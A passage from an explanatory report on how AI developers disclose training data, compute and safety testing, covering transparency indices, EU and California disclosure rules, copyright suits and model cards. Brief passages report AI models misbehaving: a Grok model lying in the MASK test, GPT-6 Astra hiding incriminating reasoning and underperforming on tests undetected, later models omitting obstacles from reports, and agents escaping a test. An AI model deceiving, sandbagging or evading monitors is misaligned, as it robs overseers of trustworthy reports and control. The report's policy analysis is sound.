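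The two projects also collect and judge information differently. Mamirov and colleagues use software that searches the public web for material on each item, without asking companies for information. Three language models each label the material as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority label is used. Superficial material still earns some credit, whereas an FMTI answer that misses part of the criterion earns none. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3 in total.

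Mamirov and colleagues argue that public sources are the fairer test, because regulators and users can only rely on what they can find. This objection to the FMTI is weaker than it sounds, since Stanford publishes the companies' reports. The Atlas's low cost is an advantage, because someone could rerun it whenever a company releases a model, while the 2025 FMTI took a year. But the FMTI team's experience is a reason to distrust fully automatic scores. Their own agent often returned material that looked relevant but was not, and it took expertise to notice. If the Atlas's models make the same mistake, its scores will be too high.

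The Atlas also seems less finished, since its text describes 23 items but its scoring table lists 36. It is more useful for showing which subjects a company's documents leave out than for ranking companies.

### Progress after release

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers only what companies disclose about their models after release. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, who wrote the report, reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations. According to Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, these include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft but not xAI. The report breaks four practices into 19 processes. It rates how much progress the leaders and the rest of the field made between 2025 and 2026, but does not rank the organisations.

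Leaders made significant progress on sharing information about how people use their models. They made moderate progress on the other three practices: research on social impact, reporting of incidents and policy violations, and sharing of user feedback. The rest of the field made moderate progress on research and feedback but limited progress on incident reporting. The review's ratings of the rest of the field on usage information are inconsistent, with limited progress in one table and moderate progress in another.

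The review found that the public knows more than ever about AI use and its possible effects on jobs, but still does not know how often harms and serious incidents occur. For example, companies report child sexual abuse material but not how common most other misuse is.

This progress is compatible with the FMTI's low scores because Partnership on AI rates how much companies change, and a company can make significant progress while still disclosing little. On average, companies satisfied only 25% of the FMTI's indicators on usage data. Anthropic satisfied 60%, and Wan and colleagues describe it as a leader in the area.

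### Does scoring change what companies do?

When the FMTI began, Rishi Bommasani, one of its leaders, hoped that showing developers how they compared with competitors would "motivate them to improve their transparency" (Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the best evidence that it did. The researchers kept the original 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports instead of searching for the information themselves. Fourteen companies agreed, and on average they made new information public on 16.6 indicators, which explains much of the rise in the mean score from 37 to 58. Several disclosed their training compute for the first time. Some of the other disclosures took little effort, such as statements that a company had not used human labour to create its training data.

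Security is another example. Some of the same researchers had studied 16 companies that promised the White House they would protect their model weights, and found that by the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 FMTI, eight of 13 companies described their protections. The two sets of companies differ, so the numbers don't measure the index's effect precisely, but Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to disclosures that companies made for the index.

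Indices have limited influence on what companies disclose. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Wan and colleagues report that the share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Companies that disclose something for an index may not keep doing so. AI21 Labs, for example, published its compute and energy figures one year and withheld them for its next model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but see little to gain from a very high one. If so, the risk of a low score can push a large company to disclose a little more, but it is unlikely to get the company to reveal what it most wants to keep secret.

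### Objections to the scores

One objection is that the FMTI measures effort as well as openness. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Wan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer two explanations. Companies that write reports can add facts that were not public before, which makes them more transparent. They may also be more open to begin with. To test the second explanation, the researchers looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable weights or a change log, where writing a report should make no difference. Companies that wrote reports still satisfied more of the six, 4.6 on average against 3.5. But this gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, so much of the difference in total scores probably comes from writing a report. Anthropic's 46 may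 therefore understate its openness relative to companies that wrote their own reports, although its staff responded at length to the draft scores.

A more serious objection is that a disclosure can satisfy an indicator without being useful or true. The developer Writer earned every point for usage data, even though no company gave detailed figures for how much people use its model, partly because a company can earn points by explaining that its customers hold the information. IBM formatted almost all its answers like the samples in the instructions, which makes them easy to compare but suggests that it wrote them to satisfy the scorers. The researchers check answers against the criteria, not against the company's records, so a false answer could earn a point.

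The researchers responded mainly by tightening the criteria in 2025. A company now earns the points for reproducible tests only if it releases the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM met this stricter standard. The change addresses some empty disclosures but keeps the equal weighting, under which an organisation chart earns as much credit as the results of risk tests. Unequal weights also have a drawback, as Mamirov and colleagues admit, because companies could improve their Atlas scores by concentrating on the heavily weighted safety sections. They argue that their system gives less credit to superficial text and that comparisons with other companies and over time would expose selective disclosure, but neither safeguard would deal with a detailed account that is wrong.

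The FMTI team has ties to companies it scores. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. Three others had earlier worked or interned at Google or Meta, and the Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with Google and IBM, the top scorer. Wan and colleagues disclose these ties and state that they had settled every score before Klyman joined Google, that Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions, and that the partnerships did not affect the results. The criteria and the companies' answers are public, so anyone who suspects that the researchers favoured IBM can score its report again.

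## What do developers reveal about training data and compute?

Wan and colleagues found that data and compute, two of the main inputs to a model, are among the topics on which companies disclose least. The EU and California now require developers to publish an account of their training data, but neither requires them to tell the public how much compute they used.

Frontier developers' published documents mostly describe training data only in broad categories. A full account would list the sources and how much data came from each. It would distinguish data the developer licensed, crawled from the web, took from its own users, generated with other AI models or paid people to write, and include details of what the developer filtered out. An author could then look for her own books, and a researcher could check whether the training data included the answers to a test.

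### The EU's summary of training content

Providers in the EU fill in a standard form, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". In the first part, they identify themselves and the model, then list the kinds of data, their approximate size, the languages and the latest collection date. The second part covers six kinds of source: public datasets, private datasets, web crawling, user data, synthetic data and other sources. In the third, providers describe how they respect opt-outs by copyright holders and remove illegal content.

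The table compares two completed forms, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), with DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the accompanying model card (DeepSeek, 2026).

| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4, report and model card |
|---|---|---|---|
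| Size | Over 10 trillion tokens of text; over 1 billion images | The same, plus over 1 million hours each of audio and video | 32 trillion tokens (Flash) or 33 trillion (Pro) |
| Named public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | None |
| Licensed data | Yes, without names | Neither yes nor no; "broad partnerships" | Yes, without names |
| User data | Feedback, and chats and coding sessions that users allow | ChatGPT and Codex use, subject to opt-outs | Possibly a small part of the question-and-answer data |
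| Synthetic data | Kinds of model only | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed models | Some question-and-answer pairs made automatically |
| Human work | "Preference data", with no details of who produced it | Examples by vendors and "experienced professionals" | Question-and-answer pairs by its own research team |
| Filtering | One sentence on illegal content | Several methods that "may" apply; a list of piracy sites | Removes mass-produced web pages; screens for personal information |

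The form offers only three broad bands for the amount of text used: under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. A company that used 11 trillion tokens would tick the same box as one that used 100 trillion. DeepSeek's technical report gives a more useful figure than either American company gives in its form.

The yes-or-no answers can also mislead. One question is whether the provider trained on users' interactions with the model, and the next is whether it trained on their interactions with its other products. OpenAI answered no to the first and yes to the second, listing ChatGPT and Codex as the other products. Anthropic answered yes to both. Both companies train on conversations, subject to users' settings, but a reader who compared only the first answers would conclude that OpenAI doesn't. Anthropic also discloses that it may train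 on its employees' use of unreleased models.

On web crawling, the form asks for a summary of "the most relevant domain names". OpenAI listed types of site, such as patent repositories and community sites. Anthropic did the same and added that the sites include ones ending in .com, .org and .net. Both companies name their crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot, so website owners can block them in future. But an owner can't tell from either form whether the crawler has already copied their site.

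No separate question covers paid human work. OpenAI described this work under "other sources". Anthropic instead used that section to report that some of its data "comes from acquired physical texts". Neither company says how many people it or its vendors paid, or how much they were paid.

Google, Meta and xAI have also published summaries. Google answered only three of the six questions about sources, according to Kieran Maynard, who built a dataset of the forms. He warns that a blank in Google's form means "not stated" and should not count as a no. xAI did not sign the Code of Practice's copyright chapter and states in its summary that it honours opt-out signals directly.

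### Who has published a summary, and how good are they?

The duty to publish began in August 2025, but the large developers mostly ignored the template for the first year, when the Commission could not yet fine them. OpenAI and Google put short descriptions in the model cards for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. These fell far short of the detail the template requires, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. Small open-source projects took the lead on the early summaries, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a March 2026 article in Tech Policy Press.

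The prospect of fines seems to have led more developers to publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is labelled "v1" and dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release and three days before enforcement began. By 7 August the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80. It now includes DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, whereas in August MiniMax was the only Chinese company. Some of the growth may come from better searching, since AIAL complained that companies had put the documents in obscure places.

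AIAL also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. They include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and 14 Google models. AIAL calls this analysis preliminary, and a company may believe that the summary for one model covers another. The list also has no summary from IBM or Writer, the two companies with the highest scores in the 2025 FMTI, so a high score on that voluntary index does not seem to guarantee that a company publishes the summaries the law requires.

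AIAL grades each summary on transparency and usefulness, using a method from the peer-reviewed paper *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The transparency grade covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade covers how easily readers can access and understand the information.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
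|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | A | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

These grades are rough, so the small gaps between frontier developers don't mean much. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gave Anthropic's entry on private datasets 100% for usefulness, although Anthropic names no dataset there and says only that they cover "diverse domains and content types". AIAL's specific complaints are more persuasive, because anyone can check them against the forms. In August, AIAL found that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most cited Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which edition they used, and each edition contains different pages.

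The A grades show that a developer can fill in the form well, but OpenAI or Google might find it harder. Apertus's developers used public datasets and ran no crawler of their own, according to Maynard, so they had much less to list and probably fewer secrets to protect. AIAL reports that the EU's AI Office is now investigating compliance, and the outcome will show how much detail the Commission will require.

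### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers much smaller developers than SB 53, with no minimum company size. It applies to generative AI systems released to Californians since January 2022, with a few exemptions, such as for national security. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The summary must address 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, the collection dates and any use of synthetic data (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Developers must also state whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information, which the EU form does not directly require.

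PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic kept close to the statute's words "high-level summary" and left out details of individual datasets. OpenAI grouped the data for all its systems together and said it began collecting data around 2018. But its EU form for GPT-6 Astra gives a crawling period that starts in March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. OpenAI may have counted old web pages that someone else had collected, but it doesn't explain the date, and the documents are too general for readers to resolve the discrepancy.

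AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own, so California would probably have to sue under its Unfair Competition Law to enforce it. The state has not settled how much detail it can demand.

xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that California is violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. It adds that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals which data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information, which states have more freedom to require, and that xAI has not identified a particular secret it would have to reveal.

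In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that he found xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed. The Knight Institute filed a brief supporting the law, arguing that the public needs this information to make informed decisions as consumers and citizens, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

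Judge Danielle Forrest touched on a weakness in California's position at that hearing when she asked where the state's power to demand information ends. If AB 2013 requires only the broad categories companies have posted so far, xAI gives up few secrets but the public learns little. A required list of sources would help creators much more, but it would also strengthen xAI's objection. The ruling could also affect SB 53, which is open to a similar argument about compelled speech.

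### Copyright suits

Copyright suits give developers a reason to name fewer sources. Before suing, an author needs reason to believe that a company copied her work, and a published list of datasets can provide it. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first Llama model named Books3, a collection of pirated books. Authors cited that paper when they sued Meta in July. Later that month, Meta described the data for Llama 2 only as a new mix from public sources. The two events were too close together to show that the lawsuit caused the change, but the risk of naming a dataset was clear by then. The judge eventually ruled that Meta's training was fair use, which does not require permission, and the authors sought leave to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

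When its EU form asked about commercial licences, OpenAI added a third box, "Other", to the yes and no options and wrote that it does not pursue partnerships "solely for access to publicly available data". Similar caution may explain this answer, though OpenAI does not give that as its reason. A company that openly pays for training data makes it easier for plaintiffs to argue that a market for such licences exists, which can weaken a fair-use defence.

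But once a suit is under way, it can force developers to disclose far more than either disclosure law requires. In discovery, the pretrial stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents, data and testimony from the other. Courts often restrict who may see the most sensitive material, but some of it becomes public in filings and rulings.

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors, is the clearest example of a lawsuit revealing how a developer obtained training data. In a June 2025 ruling, Judge William Alsup wrote that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, and had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. He held that training on books and scanning purchased ones were fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic then settled for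 $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. The "acquired physical texts" in its summary for Claude Opus 5 may well include such scanned books. If so, the public learned from a court rather than the EU form how Anthropic acquired them.

The settlement also produced a searchable list of roughly 480,000 works, a kind of record that creators cannot get under AB 2013. The list shows which books Anthropic downloaded, but not which ones it used to train a particular model. By settling, Anthropic also avoided a trial that would probably have revealed more evidence.

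*Bartz* also gave developers more reason to keep their data sources secret. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer's liability can depend on where it got its copy of a book, so a developer that admits to using a pirate library may be conceding the most expensive part of the case. Two publishers and a group of authors have since brought three suits over books allegedly pirated to train Grok, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. AIAL found in August that none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits appeared in the EU summaries.

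Discovery depends on the company searching its own records honestly and thoroughly. In one copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used for training. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge told Meta's lawyer this "seems rather fanciful to me". But a judge who doubts an answer can order the company to look again, which the reader of an EU summary cannot do.

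### Compute

A full disclosure of compute would give the total number of operations, the type and number of chips, how long they ran and what this cost. It would also cover research runs, meaning the experiments, failed attempts and smaller trial models that came before the final one. A company that leaves these out understates the cost of developing its model.

DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model is the best-known example of partial disclosure. The full training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, according to the report as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million. DeepSeek stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments, so the figure is the cost of repeating the final run, not the total cost of developing V3.

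DeepSeek discloses less about V4. Its description of the training gives the batch sizes, learning rates and number of tokens, but not chip-hours or cost, and the model card has no compute figures either. Readers can still estimate from the 33 trillion tokens and the 49 billion parameters active for each token that pre-training V4-Pro took about 10^25 operations, close to the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

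A single compute total can also be ambiguous. After pre-training V4, DeepSeek trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained one model to imitate them all. A total that covered only that last model would omit the compute used to train the experts. Synthetic data raises the same problem. OpenAI used three earlier models to generate data for GPT-6 Astra, and a total could include or exclude the compute for that work.

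The largest American labs publish much less. OpenAI said it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips used for AI) at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. A chip count alone is a poor guide to total compute, because three months of training on the same chips would use about 13 times as much as one week.

The models that probably used the most compute tend to be the least documented, which fits the very low upstream scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in the FMTI. Wan and colleagues note that AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10^23 operations in 2024, before it stopped disclosing the figure. That is about 6% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 0.6% of California's threshold for a frontier model. Meta is a partial exception because it published chip-hours for Llama 4. Outsiders cannot test the pattern properly because the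 biggest users of compute do not publish their totals, so researchers have to estimate them.

When a company publishes a safety framework because SB 53 requires it to, the public learns that the company has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the law's compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but not which one or how far it exceeded the threshold.

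## When do model cards and system cards appear, and what do they leave out?

A card is most useful on the day a model comes out, when customers are deciding whether to use it. In 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI each released at least one important model without a card. By late 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI usually published one on release day, and critics complained more about what the cards left out.

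| Model | Release | First card | Delay in days | Pages, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 | – |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | 6 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – | – |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 | – |
| Anthropic Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 0 | 124 |
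| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | By 20 August 2025 | Up to 42 | – |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | – |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 | 26 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 0 | – |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 | 319 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 0 | Over 200 |
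| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 | Over 70 |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 0 | Over 90, in a separate safety report |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 | – |

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries only a "last updated" date. xAI may have posted an earlier version, so 42 days is the longest the delay could have been.

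### The disputed releases of 2025

Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to developers and paying subscribers from 25 March, according to Promptfoo (2025), a company that tests AI systems for security flaws. Google called this an "experimental" release, meant to gather feedback before general availability. On 2 April, a Google spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

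Critics replied that the public was already using the model and that Google was advertising it as the leader on common benchmarks. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called such failures "particularly disappointing" because the companies had promised to publish these reports.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) finally appeared on 16 April. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) quote an AI governance expert who called the card "meager". Google promised in the card to publish separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon", but had removed that sentence by 9 May. Google's fuller technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in June.

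The "experimental" label is a poor excuse for the delay. A company may reasonably hold back a full report while a model is still changing, but Google published this short card while it still called the model a preview, so it could have published one in March.

OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, only for subscribers to a $200-a-month plan. The system card came out three weeks later, as OpenAI extended the tool to cheaper plans, so the company seems to have treated the initial period as a limited release. But anyone willing to pay could use the tool during that time, and Bankston's criticism also covered this case.

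OpenAI chose not to publish a card for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). The company also said GPT-4.1 outperformed some of its existing models, particularly at programming. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, replied that such improvements made a safety report more important, because a more capable model could pose more risk.

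xAI released Grok 4 with no card, as the software developer Willison (2025) noted at the time. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted this with Musk's long-standing warnings about AI. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, accused xAI of doing nothing to assess safety before release and document the findings. He conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems too, but thought they at least did some testing. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered that it was "false" that the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities (Futurism quotes both men). Outsiders could not tell who was right, because xAI had published no results. The card it published by August covers malicious use and loss of control, but a document dated six weeks after release is weak evidence of what xAI had tested beforehand.

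### What the companies had promised

Critics accused the companies of breaking two sets of promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google, OpenAI and others pledged to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the state of the art at the time. According to the text quoted by Nolan and Kahn, the reports should include "the safety evaluations conducted", "significant limitations in performance" and "the results of adversarial testing" (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They should also cover dangerous capabilities, but only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

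At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Google, OpenAI and xAI promised to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their safety commitments. They exempted details that "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society, but agreed to share more with their home governments. They also promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing risks. Google did not answer Fortune's questions about whether British or American government testers had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro.

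In August 2025, British lawmakers called Google's delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitment and "a troubling breach of trust with governments", according to Fortune (2025).

The charge is strongest against Google. It advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as ahead of other models, so the White House pledge almost certainly covered that model. But neither pledge set a deadline, and Google could argue that it technically complied with both by publishing a card three weeks late. OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1 is better than it sounds, because the White House pledge covered only models that advanced the state of the art. xAI never joined that pledge, and the Seoul text does not mention model cards. However, xAI gave the public no test results for its most capable model for up to six weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of transparency.

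### Did SB 53 end late cards?

Every 2026 release in the table had a card by the day of deployment, as SB 53 requires. The law probably isn't the only reason, because OpenAI and Google had already published cards on release day for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, before SB 53 took effect. Newsom had signed the law before the last two of those releases, so the companies may have been preparing for it. They may also have wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

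The table is a selection, so it can't show that late cards have disappeared. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but not the Pro version. OpenAI described GPT-5 Pro in the GPT-5 card as the Thinking model with a setting that runs more computation in parallel. If GPT-5.4 Pro works the same way, OpenAI could argue that it is not a new model and needs no separate report, although extra computation can make a model more capable.

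A card published on time can also show that a company missed its own standard. In August 2025, xAI published a safety framework that set a 50% limit on how often a model may lie in a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1 and reported a rate of 71.9% in the model's card. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because people would use the model mainly for coding.

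OpenAI is now in a similar dispute over SB 53. In May 2026 it published its Frontier Governance Framework, the policy that SB 53 requires, which commits the company to assessing each new model for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assigning a risk tier from one to three in each category. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no such tiers in the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's allegation that OpenAI broke the law at least three times.

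OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It assesses models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and says the newer document explains how its practices match legal requirements. But the older framework has no category for loss of control. This gap is notable because OpenAI's agents had escaped a test that summer. By contrast, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has sections on loss of control and harmful manipulation.

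The cards do not include the tiers. It is less certain whether this breaks the law, since OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally, and a court would have to decide whether its framework also required it to publish them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the main ratings for GPT-6.2 in November were still for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement.

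### Why page counts mislead

In a July 2026 comparison, the card for Claude Fable 5 was 319 pages long, GPT-5.6's was 77 and Gemini 3's was 26. Google DeepMind lists a card for Gemini 3.5 Flash dated 19 May 2026, but the comparison reported none for Gemini 3.5, so it either omitted that card by mistake or referred to a different Gemini 3.5 model.

Page counts of 319 and 26 exaggerate how much more Anthropic discloses than Google DeepMind, which puts its full test results in separate safety reports. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists sections beyond page 90 in its table of contents. Anthropic puts nearly everything in one document, including results with little bearing on catastrophic risk, such as how well the model ran a simulated vending machine business. Its 319-page card still leaves out the model's size and architecture, as *Behold Mythos!* noted.

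Much of a long card is also routine. In his review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) skips many passages that he thinks OpenAI has to include in case something goes wrong but that "look exactly the way you would expect". These passages are a useful record, but they make it harder to find what has changed.

A short card can also become more informative without growing much. Google says in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it included more about the training data and intended uses than in earlier cards. In the same month, it published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. The fuller report for Gemini 2.5 Pro had not come out until June.

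### Three cards compared

It is better to judge a card by whether it answers specific questions than by its length. The table compares the documents for three models released within six weeks of each other in autumn 2026. For Google, these include the safety report as well as the card.

| | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk decision | Released in two forms; risk low rather than very low | Released with stronger protections against cyberattacks | Released; no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research |
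| Threshold | May give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons; below the threshold for novel ones | Critical, the highest level, for cybersecurity | Assessed against "critical" and "tracked" capability levels |
| Safeguards | Real-time classifiers; Mythos for vetted users only | Monitoring whenever outside users' models use tools; stricter refusals for high-risk users | Safeguards during use, account enforcement and a trusted-access programme |
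| Known failures | Finished model tended to refuse biology test questions | Harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | Sections on cheating, overreach and awareness of being tested |
| Changes since testing | Several biology scores come from an earlier snapshot | Dated change log, including corrected health scores | Google's list of cards gives only the latest date |
| Redactions | Training data described as a "proprietary mix" | One sentence on the training data | Framework lets Google reserve some disclosures for governments |

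All three companies explain their safeguards at length, but their accounts of failures are often more informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors noticing when instructed to do so. OpenAI stresses that it saw such evasion mostly when it had asked the model for it. Even so, the drop in flags deserves less weight, because a model that is harder to monitor may also draw fewer of them.

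Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to Astra's card that the absence of observed failures does not mean Astra is reliable in every setting. It also removed a chart that it thought might confuse readers. Both changes probably improved the card, but many customers and journalists would have already read the original version.

In November, OpenAI was again frank about problems. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work.

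A reader also needs to know whether the company tested the model it released. Samadi praises OpenAI for warning, in its card for the older o1 model, that it had tested a near-final version and that the released version might behave differently.

Redactions are the hardest item to compare, because a company can leave something out without saying so. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) explains that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows it to redact or summarise findings to protect safety or intellectual property. Readers may not be able to tell that a summary omits something, as they could with a blacked-out passage.

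### When a model or its card changes

Companies often document a new version of a model by amending an earlier card. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2's safety measures as "largely the same" as those in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so a reader who wants the full account has to consult all three documents. In the GPT-5.1 addendum, OpenAI updated its basic safety scores and added tests for signs of psychosis or mania in users and for emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

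OpenAI has used several formats for the GPT-6 family. It first covered GPT-6 Sol and Luna in an appendix to the Astra card on 22 September, then covered their updated versions in a separate document, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on 7 October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra and repeats many of the same kinds of tests, including those for jailbreaks and mental health. An appendix also covers Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, which run on Astra.

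Google also sometimes refers readers to an older card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers them to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for acceptable uses and for more on the model's limitations. This avoids repetition, but readers have to trust that Google checked that the old text still applies.

Models can also change after release under the same name. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. A customer who reads a model's original card may therefore be using a version that behaves somewhat differently from the one described.

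Change logs help readers follow such revisions. In the June card for Fable 5, Anthropic recorded that it had replaced its description of the safeguards on work to develop advanced language models, and that the model had done best on the vending test at "high" effort, not "max". For Claude Mythos Preview in April, it logged the removal of a quotation attributed to Claude. Google DeepMind's list of model cards is less helpful because it dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card to 27 June 2025, the day of an update, so readers can't see when the first card appeared.

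### Models used only inside the company

SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a model is released, so a company's staff may use an unreleased model for months on sensitive work, including developing its successors, without a public card. Anthropic's periodic risk reports partly fill this gap.

OpenAI now describes internal use in its system cards. The Astra card reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, encrypted the model's weights and used tools to monitor all internal use of the model. Astra also had to pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use before most staff could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI paused work that didn't meet the new rules. This is more detail than the law requires, but OpenAI published it only when it released Astra, and would not have published a system card if it had kept the model in-house.

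*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake that the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

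## Can outsiders check the test results that developers report?

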